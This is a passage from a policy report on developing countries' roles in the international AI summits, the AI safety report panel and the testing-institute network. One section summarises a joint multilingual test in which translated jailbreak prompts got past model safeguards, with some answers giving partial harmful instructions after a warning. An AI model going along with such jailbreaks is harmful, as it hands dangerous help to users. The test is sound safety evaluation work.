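Outside Africa, no group of developing countries has a common AI strategy like the African Union's. Latin American ministers have agreed a series of declarations based on human rights, and Southeast Asian governments share a voluntary guide aimed largely at companies. South Asia has no regional text on AI. These governments did not act as a bloc at the summits, and neighbours often made different choices about whether to take part.

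| Region | Regional text on AI | Endorsed all four summit texts | Endorsed in New Delhi | Notable absences in New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago Declaration (2023) and later roadmaps | Chile | 13 of 33 states | Argentina, Uruguay |
| Southeast Asia, without Singapore | ASEAN guide (2024) | Indonesia | 4 of 10 | Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam |
| South Asia | None | India | 6 of 8 | Pakistan |

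### The Santiago process

Ministers and officials from 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries met in Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023, just over a week before the Bletchley summit. Chile's science ministry organised the meeting with the UN agency UNESCO and the regional development bank, CAF, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), the ministers complained that developing countries had been absent from or poorly represented in global technology governance. They wanted their people to take part in research and development, not just supply raw data and label it by hand.

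The ministers based their text on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. They adopted all ten of its principles, as Okolo and Raji point out, but did not sort AI risks into categories, which the African Union later did. They agreed to analyse whether their countries needed new AI laws but did not promise to pass any. They also called for more investment, shared computing infrastructure and monitoring of AI's effects on workers.

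The ministers declared that the region could benefit from coordinated positions on the future of AI, both at home and internationally. This clause could have mattered a good deal at the AI summits. In *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence*, InvestChile, the Chilean government's investment agency, described the aim as finding "a common voice". To pursue it, the countries set up a working group led by Chile to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI.

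The second regional summit took place in Montevideo a year later. In the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), ministers approved a roadmap with five priorities: governance and regulation, talent and the future of work, protection of vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. Uruguay took over the working group from Chile. UNESCO and CAF offered to continue as its technical secretariat and to help fund the roadmap. The planned council does not appear in the text, and the ministers stressed each country's right to set policy according to its own interests.

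They also promised to meet every year, but the third summit took place only in June 2026, twenty months after the second. In Santo Domingo, the governments adopted a second roadmap, with a 12-month timetable, and made the working group permanent, according to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). The planned products include a regional group of disinformation specialists and a playbook for responding to incidents. In *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), Federico Lecumberry, a Uruguayan professor of machine learning, welcomed the work on disinformation but noted that the word "sovereignty" was missing. In Montevideo, ministers had presented the first roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's digital sovereignty.

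The Santiago process therefore has a secretariat and a plan that governments can check, both of which the AI summits lack. But there is little sign that Latin American governments used it to prepare for the summits. Only 10 of the 20 countries that signed in Santiago endorsed the New Delhi text. The other 10 include Uruguay and the Dominican Republic, which was due to host the region's own summit four months later.

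The process that produced the Santiago and Montevideo declarations also had little influence on the wording of the summit texts. In the Paris text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories acknowledged the UNESCO recommendation and the African Union's AI strategy, but neither of the two Latin American declarations. The New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, mentions neither UNESCO nor human rights, yet it was endorsed by ten governments that had put human rights at the centre of their own declaration.

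### Chile, Mexico and Uruguay

Chile is the only Latin American country to have endorsed all four main summit texts. Britain added it to the Bletchley list at the last moment, and the meeting in Santiago the week before may have helped. Mexico joined in Seoul and has endorsed every text since. Uruguay endorsed the Paris statement four months after taking over the regional working group, but has endorsed none of the others.

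In Chile and Mexico, legislators have proposed rules much stricter than anything in a summit text. The Chilean bill that Okolo and Raji describe would cover any AI system operating in the country, even one deployed from abroad. It sorts systems into four levels of risk, the highest of which is "unacceptable". A Mexican bill from April 2024 would require official approval before a company deployed a system. Mexico and Uruguay were also among five Latin American countries that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. None of the five had signed it by July 2025. These governments could pursue regulation elsewhere, which may be why they did not press for it at the summits.

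National AI policies seem to matter for endorsement in Latin America, as they do in Africa. Okolo and Raji name six countries in the region with an AI strategy or policy: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. Five of them, all except Uruguay, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, compared with eight of the region's other 27 states. Uruguay had officials who could deal with the declaration, and why it did not endorse it is unknown.

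### Brazil and the missing United Nations

Brazil came to the New Delhi summit with a more definite position than its neighbours. According to *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026), Brazil had made AI governance a central subject of its G20 presidency in 2024 and argued that developing countries needed a meaningful say in it. In 2025 it chaired BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies that includes China and India, and the group's leaders called on the United Nations to lead on global AI rules.

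Brazil's President Lula told the summit on 19 February 2026 that "when few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination," according to Planalto's *Mission to India* (2026), the presidency's page on the trip. He accused a handful of conglomerates of taking data from citizens, companies and public bodies without returning a fair share of the value, a complaint close to the ministers' in Santiago. He also linked the regulation of large technology firms to human rights, privacy and the protection of creative industries, according to LatestLY's *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI governance at India summit*.

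Lula's main demand was that the United Nations lead AI governance. He mentioned the Global Partnership on AI, which began within the G7, and China's plan for an international AI organisation focused on developing countries. But he said that "none of these forums can replace the universality of the United Nations", according to ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*.

The final text mentions neither the United Nations nor multilateralism (decision-making between governments). Instead, the signatories called for "multistakeholder engagement", in which companies and other organisations take part alongside states. James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, argues in CircleID's *AI* that this puts poorer countries at a disadvantage. States are formally equal in a multilateral body, but in a multistakeholder one, participants with more money and technical power tend to have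 more influence, and few developing countries can match a large AI company in either. As Görgen also notes, the declaration never mentions developing countries or the Global South, although even the Bletchley Declaration had a sentence about them.

According to Görgen's account in CircleID, Lula was reluctant to sign for these reasons, and Brazil endorsed the text only at the last minute. Görgen gives no source, and Dias relies on the same account, so the claim warrants some caution, though it fits what Lula had said in public.

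Brazil's position had fared better in Paris, where the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to two planned UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. A year later India left the UN out of its own summit's declaration, although it had joined the BRICS call for UN leadership between the two summits. The most likely reason is that India wanted the support of the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the New Delhi declaration. If so, India dropped something Brazil wanted because the United States did not want it.

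Lula had good reasons to avoid a public confrontation. He was in India for a state visit as well as the summit, and the two governments signed agreements on critical minerals and digital cooperation and set a trade target of $20 billion over five years. India had been in much the same position in Paris. Brazil's own stance on technology companies also has limits. After his speech, Lula met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and discussed Brazil's plan to attract data centre investment. According to Dias, Brazilian public bodies had spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years.

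Rafael Zanatta, director of the Brazilian non-profit Data Privacy Brasil, told Dias that Brazil and India approach AI quite differently. In his view, Modi had spent the previous year on an industrial policy of minerals, chips, data centres and training, closely aligned with what the United States wanted. The day after Lula's speech, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain agreement. Brazil is not a member.

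### Argentina's absence

Argentina is the most populous Latin American country missing from all four lists. President Javier Milei's open hostility to global governance can explain at most the absences from Paris and New Delhi. He took office in December 2023, after the Bletchley summit, and Korea and Britain largely reused the Bletchley guest list for Seoul. The previous government was willing to endorse texts on AI, as it had signed the Santiago Declaration only days before Bletchley.

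Argentina's earlier refusals explain quite well why it did not sign the Paris statement. Signing would have required Milei to accept much of what he had just rejected elsewhere. In September 2024, Argentina dissociated itself from the UN's Pact for the Future, as El Cronista's *Argentina sin Agenda 2045 de la ONU* (2024) reported. That November, it was the only G20 member not to sign a declaration on AI by the group's parliamentarians, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina refuses to sign G20 statement on regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Milei then endorsed only part of the G20 leaders' declaration in Rio de Janeiro and rejected the UN's 2030 development agenda, according to MercoPress' *Rio G20 Declaration signed* (2024). He said that "global governance" had come to mean impositions on nations and citizens, NotiPress reported. The Paris statement, issued three months later,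 refers to the UN's development goals, gender equality and the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future.

It is harder to explain why Argentina did not endorse the New Delhi declaration, which contains none of those references, mentions respect for national sovereignty and consists of voluntary measures. The United States, led by Milei's ally Donald Trump, endorsed it. Milei's government had not refused all talks on AI either, since it took part in a regional ministerial summit in Cartagena in August 2024, according to the Colombian technology ministry, MinTIC (2024). Argentina may have seen little point in endorsing another international text.

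### Southeast Asia's voluntary guide

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The guide has seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, which resemble the OECD's. Governments can use the guide, but much of it is practical advice for companies.

A company following the guide judges how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how severe that harm could be, then decides how much control people should keep. Okolo and Raji explain that a minimal-risk system can run with very little oversight, a medium-risk system needs people to step in when necessary, and a high-risk system needs human control at all times. For example, an online shop might let software recommend shoes unsupervised, while a hospital would have a doctor approve every diagnosis. The guide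 includes case studies and a template for assessing risk. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it has no category of forbidden uses.

ASEAN also encourages its members to invest in AI companies, fund research and retrain workers. All this makes the guide friendlier to business than the bills in Chile or Mexico. Glimpse from the Globe's *Missing SEA(t)* criticises the guide for being non-binding, because ASEAN cannot penalise a member that does not follow it. But binding rules would have been difficult for such a varied group. On a 2022 index of governments' readiness for AI, Singapore scored 84.1 and Malaysia 67.4, while Laos and Cambodia scored about 31.

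The guide's greater weakness, for the summits, is that it contains no common demands for ministers to make in Paris or New Delhi. It can help a company decide how closely to supervise a system.

### Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore

Indonesia and the Philippines were the only developing countries from Southeast Asia at the first summit. Both also endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul, so Glimpse from the Globe wrongly reports that Singapore was the region's only delegation there. In Seoul, the Philippine technology secretary, Ivan John Uy, spoke of putting safety first, fostering innovation and ensuring inclusivity. These were the summit's official themes, so his remarks show that the Philippines supported the summits but not what it wanted from them.

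Singapore can act as a go-between because it belongs to ASEAN and has joined the G7 countries in the small leaders' groups. It was the only Southeast Asian member of the Global Partnership on AI, according to Glimpse from the Globe. Its SEA-LION project builds language models for Southeast Asian languages, so it has some practical experience of a problem its neighbours share.

But Singapore has no mandate to speak for other Southeast Asian states, and its interests often differ from theirs. It has the money and expertise to test AI models itself, whereas Cambodia or Laos would depend on the results of others. Its presence in the leaders' groups gave the region a useful, well-informed participant, but no Southeast Asian government without the capacity to test models was there to press for wider sharing of results.

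### Staying out of the rivalry

Most Southeast Asian governments try to avoid choosing between the United States and China. Glimpse from the Globe argues that this keeps them away from AI summits. It describes the British summit as a gathering of mostly American-aligned countries, and Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference and the BRICS meetings as venues for Chinese interests. Full participation in either kind of meeting could look like taking sides.

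Non-alignment is a weak explanation for why some Southeast Asian governments did not endorse the texts of the four summits. China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, so a Southeast Asian government could endorse any of those three without offending Beijing. The United States refused to endorse the Paris text, but both powers endorsed the New Delhi text, which should have made it the safest to endorse. Indonesia has shown that a country can also stay non-aligned by joining groups on both sides. It joined BRICS in January 2025, is seeking to join the OECD and has endorsed all four summit texts.

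Non-alignment matters more when joining one group means staying out of another. TechCentral reported on a draft American letter that warned partners against also joining a Chinese-led AI organisation, which is the kind of demand these governments want to avoid. An AI summit that imposes few obligations on its members may therefore suit them.

Other explanations account only partly for the absence of some Southeast Asian countries. Glimpse from the Globe also blames invitation-only meetings, which favour countries with advanced research, and notes that most Southeast Asian states spend less than 1% of GDP on research and development. This could explain absences from Bletchley and Seoul, but France and India invited almost every country. A lack of AI policy seems to explain absences in Africa and Latin America, but it does not explain those in Southeast Asia. Thailand and Vietnam have national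 AI strategies, and Malaysia has been working on AI ethics guidelines, yet none of the three endorsed the New Delhi declaration, while Cambodia and Myanmar did.

Thailand had a direct stake in the Paris statement, which it endorsed, because the text named a global forum on AI ethics that Thailand was about to host with UNESCO and said the signatories looked forward to it. The New Delhi text contained nothing comparable for Thailand. The date of the New Delhi summit was a problem for Vietnam because it fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, the country's main holiday. But India kept accepting endorsements after the summit, and neither Vietnam nor Malaysia had endorsed any earlier text. The summit series has probably just been a low priority for both countries. At the time, they were courting foreign technology companies and drafting their own rules, and neither task required a summit declaration.

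### South Asia beyond India

India was the only South Asian country to endorse any of the first three summit texts. Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka joined it in endorsing the New Delhi text. Six of South Asia's eight states, all but Afghanistan and Pakistan, thus endorsed that text, a higher share than in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

The five countries' ties with India probably explain the change better than a sudden interest in AI governance. New Delhi was also close and cheap to reach. Geneva is much farther, and governments such as those of Nepal and the Maldives will have to decide whether the trip is worthwhile.

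The eight South Asian states had no common position. All of them belong to the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, but it has not held a leaders' summit since 2014, mainly because of the conflict between India and Pakistan. Without a working regional body, a small state such as Bhutan had to deal with India directly or rely on its own few officials. India could present its neighbours' endorsements as support for its leadership, whether or not those neighbours had influenced the text.

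Pakistan's absence from New Delhi is easy to understand, since the summit took place less than a year after its armed conflict with India. India's role as co-chair may also have discouraged it from attending the Paris summit. Neither reason applies to Bletchley or Seoul, which Pakistan missed because of the guest lists that Britain and Korea drew up. Pakistan has a national AI strategy and about 250 million people, more than any country on the Bletchley list except China, India, the United States and Indonesia.

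### Rights, investment and infrastructure

Latin American ministers have made the strongest case for rights and regulation. They want states to prevent discrimination, protect privacy and hold companies responsible for harm, and several of their parliaments have worked on such laws. But the same governments also want more investment from the companies they hope to regulate, as shown by Lula's meeting with Pichai and the Santiago Declaration's call for more investment.

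Southeast Asian governments put more weight on adoption and investment. According to Glimpse from the Globe, young AI firms in Southeast Asia were receiving only $1.7 billion of the roughly $20 billion going into the Asia-Pacific region. These governments therefore have reason to worry that strict rules would send investors elsewhere. Their safety concerns are often about crime. Organised scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos defraud people across the region, and AI can make their messages more convincing. Glimpse from the Globe criticises the Paris summit for barely discussing such threats. Cambodia and Myanmar endorsed the New Delhi text, but it doesn't mention fraud.

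Infrastructure is the most widely shared priority. Latin American governments included it in both of their roadmaps. South Asia's smaller states have no regional text setting out their priorities, but the declaration they endorsed in New Delhi describes digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity as "prerequisites for deploying AI". Many people in these countries still lack a reliable internet connection, and the declaration does not specify who should pay for providing one.

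The New Delhi declaration is closest to the Southeast Asian approach. It favours wide adoption, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, all of which would fit in the ASEAN guide. Latin American governments had more reason to object, because the text leaves out the rights on which they had based their regional process. Yet 39% of countries in Latin America and the Caribbean endorsed it, almost the same share as in Southeast Asia excluding Singapore (40%).

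## Seats on the scientific report panel and in the safety institute network

Two expert bodies grew out of the early summits and have kept working between summits. A panel of nominees advises on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI and its risks. A network of government institutes develops and compares ways of testing models. Developing countries hold nine of the 32 seats on the panel and one of the ten in the network.

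### Who writes the safety report

The countries at Bletchley asked for the report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The second edition came out in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the experts Bengio led had full discretion over its content. A country's influence on the text therefore depends on which role its experts have.

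| Role in the 2026 edition | People | From developing countries | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 0 | Leads the work and has final responsibility |
| Writing team | 33 | 0 | Drafts the text and considers the feedback |
| Senior advisers | 24 | 2 | Review a consolidated draft |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 9 | Reviews the same draft and gives "technical feedback only" |

The table counts panel members by the government or organisation that nominated them, and everyone else by the institution listed next to their name. About two thirds of the writers worked at American or British universities and research groups. Most of the others were in continental Europe or Canada, and one was at Concordia AI in Beijing. The two senior advisers from developing countries were at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile.

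A researcher's institution is an imperfect guide to where they come from, because someone from Lagos or Delhi may work at Oxford. But a researcher who works abroad does little to build up expertise at home.

Panel members receive a consolidated draft only after subject experts have commented on early versions, and the writers then use the panel's comments "where appropriate", according to Bengio and colleagues. If a member still disagrees, the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) allow the writers to note dissenting views.

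In the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives small states real influence but also lets large ones weaken sentences they dislike. Under the same rule, both Rwanda and China could object to a paragraph in the AI report. Keeping governments at a distance avoids this problem, but it also means that the panel, on which nine developing countries have seats, cannot change the text by itself. Some organisations without a government seat had a similar chance to comment, including the African Centre for Technology Studies, India's Digital Futures Lab and the Kenyan company Qhala.

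### How one guest list fixed the seats

Britain gave panel seats to the 30 countries it had invited to Bletchley, plus the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, according to the UK government's July 2025 list of members, *International AI Safety Report*. Two of the 30, Mexico and New Zealand, were not among the 28 countries on the Bletchley list, so an invitation was enough to secure a seat, even for a country with no recorded place at the summit.

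Nine developing countries have seats on the 2026 panel: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. They make up 31% of the panel's 29 countries, almost the same share as at Bletchley and Seoul. Of all developing countries, 9% have a seat, compared with 23% of other UN members.

France and India later opened their summits to about a hundred countries, but the panel added no new countries. Of the 40 developing countries that have endorsed at least one summit text, 31 have no seat on it, including South Africa, Egypt, Bangladesh and Colombia. The guest list that British officials drew up in 2023 still determined who reviewed the scientific report more than two years later, which they probably did not expect.

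In July 2025 the Philippines and Australia had not nominated anyone to the panel. Both had done so by the time the 2026 edition appeared, and Australia's nominee was Liming Zhu of its national science agency, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The Philippines may have lost little by the delay, because the planning phase only ended that July and the panel's main job is to review a later draft. The United States had a commerce department lawyer on the panel in July 2025 but is not on the 2026 panel.

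Brazil, Chile and India nominated professors to the panel, while Kenya and Nigeria nominated an official and an adviser from their technology ministries. Rwanda chose Crystal Rugege, who runs the technology centre that co-hosted the Kigali summit. Professors are likely to give better technical feedback, but officials may be more useful for the panel's other task, promoting the findings at home.

### A narrower second edition

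The 2026 edition covers fewer of the subjects that developing countries have raised. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, such as help with cyberattacks or loss of human control. The first edition, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The African Union lists bias, privacy and environmental damage among the risks of AI.

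Bengio writes that the change followed "extensive consultation" and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN's 40-member scientific panel. He co-chairs that panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines (South Centre, 2026). This is a sensible division of labour, but it means that the nine countries now advise on a report that leaves out much of what their regions have called harmful. It is not known whether their nominees supported the change.

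The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes how unequally people use AI. At least 700 million people were using leading systems every week, and in some countries more than half the population used AI. Across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the share was probably still below 10%.

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the edition's three forewords, alongside Bengio and a British minister. He had this prominent place because India was hosting the next summit. He linked AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and the readiness of institutions, and called fair access to compute and data "essential". The scientific text makes no policy recommendations, so it contains no counterpart to his point.

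### Kenya in the institute network

The network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only developing country among them and the only member that had not been in the small leaders' group at the Seoul summit. Its special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, attended the first meeting and called Kenya a founding member, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

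Kenya's membership in the safety institute network is probably the clearest result of the Bletchley leaders' vague promise to support testing in developing countries. It gave Kenya a regular place in discussions of testing that governments had previously held without any developing country.

In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government said the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities".

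The network works mostly on methods, which fits its new name. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice, covering topics such as how to choose benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and make results comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France published papers on open questions alongside it. The French paper, on what to test when money, computing power and staff are short, should be useful to Kenya.

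Better methods do not settle which harms are worth measuring. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), a Kenya-based policy researcher on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, argues that the global safety agenda increasingly measures one category of risk and overlooks others. Members also bring national interests to the network. Before the New Delhi summit, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

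### What the joint tests involved

The members have published three joint tests, which show what each institute does. One examined whether AI models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked.

The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (using prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). They translated these into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute ran the tests on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model classified the answers as acceptable or not, and people at the institutes then checked the results in their assigned languages.

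Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, usually within 10–15% of the English results, and jailbreaking was the hardest threat to stop. In Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway, so a Kenyan bank or clinic choosing a model could not assume that an answer with a warning was safe. Invented or garbled text was more common in Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Most of the results come from a single run with few human reviewers, so the exact gaps between languages are uncertain.

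Kenya checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. It did more in July 2025, in a later test of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which examined every member's role, found that Kenyan staff built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Besides Kenya and the two leading institutes, Singapore's and Britain's, only one institute contributed new tasks. The Kiswahili part covered openly malicious users, ordinary users who gave ambiguous or risky instructions, and ordinary users whose requests could do harm if an agent carried them out carelessly (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

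Kenya raised risks that matter at home, and the safety institute network tested models for them. This is better evidence of influence than attendance at a meeting.

There is no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the three tests. Adan and colleagues distinguish between deciding what to test and controlling what a test runs on, such as computing power and access to models. In the test of agents, Kenya gained some say in what to test but no control over these resources. The leading institutes ran its tasks and scored the answers with their own instruments. Four institutes outside the leading pair contributed substantially to the design, and only Kenya's did not also run models.

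Adan and colleagues call Kenya's role "extractive collaboration", their term for arrangements in which outsiders control the resources and most or all of the design. That seems harsh for a test in which Kenyan staff designed tasks and are credited among the authors. There is no record of Canada running models either, so income alone cannot explain which countries do. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents do not show whether Kenya chose its role or had no alternative.

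Their criticism of the scoring is harder to answer. In the test of agents, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice such errors had the least control over the judges.

Cost may not be the main obstacle to a larger role for Kenya. Both models in the language test were open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware could download and run them, and Japan and Australia ran separate tests. Adan and colleagues also studied African projects outside the network. One of the most independent, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used about 20 hours on advanced chips for a study of speech recognition, which a foundation paid for. Testing agents takes more computing power, but the example suggests that a modest, regular allowance could help considerably. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no dedicated computing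 power on the public record.

Adan and colleagues propose that every participant in a joint test should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The network could try this in its next test without a new agreement between governments. Pre-release access would be harder to get because companies decide who has it. None of the African projects in the study documents such access, so their evidence came too late to affect release decisions.

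### India outside the network

India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025, two months after the network first met in San Francisco, so the institute could not have attended. It is unclear why India was still not a member in July 2026, when UK AISI listed the same ten members as before. India was not avoiding the subject, since the network planned to continue its discussions at the New Delhi summit.

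India and the network both lose something by India's absence. The network tested models in Telugu and Hindi, two of the languages in which the automated judges did worst, without an Indian institute to check the results. India also has far more resources to run tests than Kenya. It has complained for some time that companies test their models mostly in English, and membership would give it a say in how the institutes measure performance in its languages.

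India's entry would double the number of developing countries in the network, but the network would still have no members from Latin America and only Singapore from Southeast Asia. More candidates may follow. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *AI Safety Institutes in the Global South* offers lessons from existing institutes to countries preparing to set up their own. Many other countries are unlikely to have an institute in the near future, so it is unclear how they would fit into a network made up of institutes.

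### A separate network from New Delhi

Research and civil society groups launched a network of their own at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. The programme listed it as the Global South AI Safety Research Network, but its founders call it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI (transcript in Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). It has fifteen member organisations, according to the Global Center on AI Governance, one of its founders. The members include India's Digital Futures Lab, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil, the Masakhane African Languages Hub and Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute. Cognizant, an American technology company, takes part through its AI lab.

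None of the fifteen members is a government, so Malaysian researchers can take part even though their government has endorsed none of the four summit texts. But the members have no official power to examine a company's model or make a ministry act on their findings.

At the launch, Thigo called the new network "timely but also late". He said the Global South had "always been excluded" from the conversation about safety, and pointed out that Kenya was the only Global South member of the network of institutes. He wanted to stop a handful of institutions from deciding which risks evaluators measure and what counts as safe. He also said researchers in poorer countries needed compute to evaluate models and lacked experience in red teaming, which is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

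"Always" is too strong, since nine developing countries have seats on the report panel and Kenya helped to design a joint test. But the record supports him on who decides. Developing countries have no one on the report's writing team, and the network's only member from a developing country has not run a model in its tests.

The founders announced five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
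- a classification of harms linked to gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- methods for evaluating AI, with a study of its effects on jobs
- tests of whether AI tools give doctors and other health workers what they need

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a problem such work could catch. In Malawi, a pregnant woman whose waters have broken may report it in the local language with words that literally mean "I have thrown away water". A health chatbot that relies on a literal translation could miss the emergency. Based on the institutes' language test, Vij and colleagues recommended adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them word for word. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane hub pointed out that even a good Kiswahili test has limits, because people speak the language differently in Nairobi and Mombasa.

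Funding is the new network's most obvious weakness. Abhishek Singh, the Indian official who had co-chaired the governance group in Paris, promised "all necessary support" from his government's AI programme but gave no figure. The Global Center on AI Governance names Canadian and British public funders for a separate African safety hub that it helps to run, but it names no funders for this network. Indian support would help but could make it awkward for members to criticise Indian systems. Urvashi Aneja, who heads Digital Futures Lab, said an Indian body would sit on the steering committee. The automatic transcript garbles its name, but she probably meant India's safety institute.

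The network also relies on people who already have other seats. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, is also India's nominee on the report panel. This usefully links the two bodies, but it also suggests that few specialists are available. At the launch, Ravindran noted that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate.

Thigo also suggested that the network publish a Global South AI safety report with a broader definition of safety. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) reports that the network announced one in May. Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate co-chair the report, which will examine how people in the Global South build and use AI, what harms result and where existing safety frameworks fall short. The network aims to publish the first edition before the Geneva summit in June 2027. Unlike Bengio's report, this one has no mandate from a summit,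 so Switzerland can decide whether to include it in the programme.

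## Severe risks from advanced AI versus access and near-term benefit

Since Bletchley, governments and researchers have disagreed about whether the AI summits should concentrate on severe risks from frontier models, or on how poorer countries can get access to AI and the harm that existing systems do in those countries. According to TIME, the series began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI, but by 2026 its main subject was adoption and development. People on both sides say they are defending the interests of developing countries.

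### The case for putting access first

The simplest argument for access is that poor countries are more likely to miss the benefits of AI than to suffer a catastrophe. A country where few people use AI could fall further behind in farming, medicine and administration even if AI never helps anyone build a weapon. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) describes a report on AI in Africa citing a projection that AI might double the growth rates of economies such as the United States and China by 2035. The report concluded that even a fraction of such growth would transform African economies.

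Defenders of the safety agenda can accept that forecast and still disagree. A country that adopts AI five years late can catch up, though with some loss, but nobody can undo a pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help. Even a small chance of such an event could outweigh a likely but moderate loss. However, people also die because of delay if AI would have improved diagnosis or crop yields in the meantime. Governments have no agreed estimate of either harm, so comparing the two can't settle the matter. *AI and the Global South* (2026), a South Centre paper, takes a middle position, predicting both large benefits and risks and recommending flexible rules that include safeguards but leave room for innovation.

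Another argument is that AI already does harm in these countries. Research ICT Africa complains that safety discussions often focus on frontier AI while ignoring targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. Segun and colleagues give an example from Ghana, where OpenAI found a self-described youth organisation using ChatGPT to try to influence the presidential election. The organisation had generated comments for its own social media posts, and OpenAI banned its accounts. In Uganda, the police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, but activists fear that the government will use the cameras against its opponents.

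The Ugandan case shows that preventing present harms and widening access can be different aims. Cheaper facial recognition would give the police more access to AI and make the activists' problem worse.

There is also a good case for leaving many present harms to national governments. Ghana can regulate political campaigning and Uganda's parliament can restrict police cameras without waiting for a summit, but neither country can stop a company abroad from releasing a dangerous model. If summit time is scarce, governments should arguably spend it on problems that none of them can solve alone. But some present harms also need collective pressure, because a small state can't easily make a foreign platform moderate posts in its languages.

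The third worry is that safety rules could themselves restrict access. According to the UK government's summary of Bletchley, some participants suggested presuming certain models dangerous until their developers had proved them safe. These models would have to pass through "gates" before deployment. Large companies could afford the tests, but a start-up in Nairobi or Dhaka that adapts a free model might lose it if the original developer no longer thought release worth the legal risk. Participants also debated open-source models, and recognised that these might pose particular safety risks but could promote innovation and transparency.

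Governments could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which would exempt most local developers. But free models keep improving, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover the ones that start-ups rely on. Raising the threshold each time would exempt the capabilities that the rules were meant to control. Of the three arguments for access, this one conflicts most clearly with frontier safety.

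### The case for keeping severe risks central

Severe harms cross borders, and the countries with the weakest defences may suffer most. A new pathogen made with an AI model's help would spread to Malawi or Nepal wherever it was made, and a country with few laboratories would probably detect it late. Public mistrust could make things worse. Segun and colleagues recall that during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, misinformation led some people to refuse treatment or attack health workers. Citing *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), they argue that lower adoption does not make AI's risks to African communities less urgent, and that existing vulnerabilities may make them more severe. The argument is plausible, but it rests on what people know about weak institutions, and nobody has measured the extra danger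 from AI.

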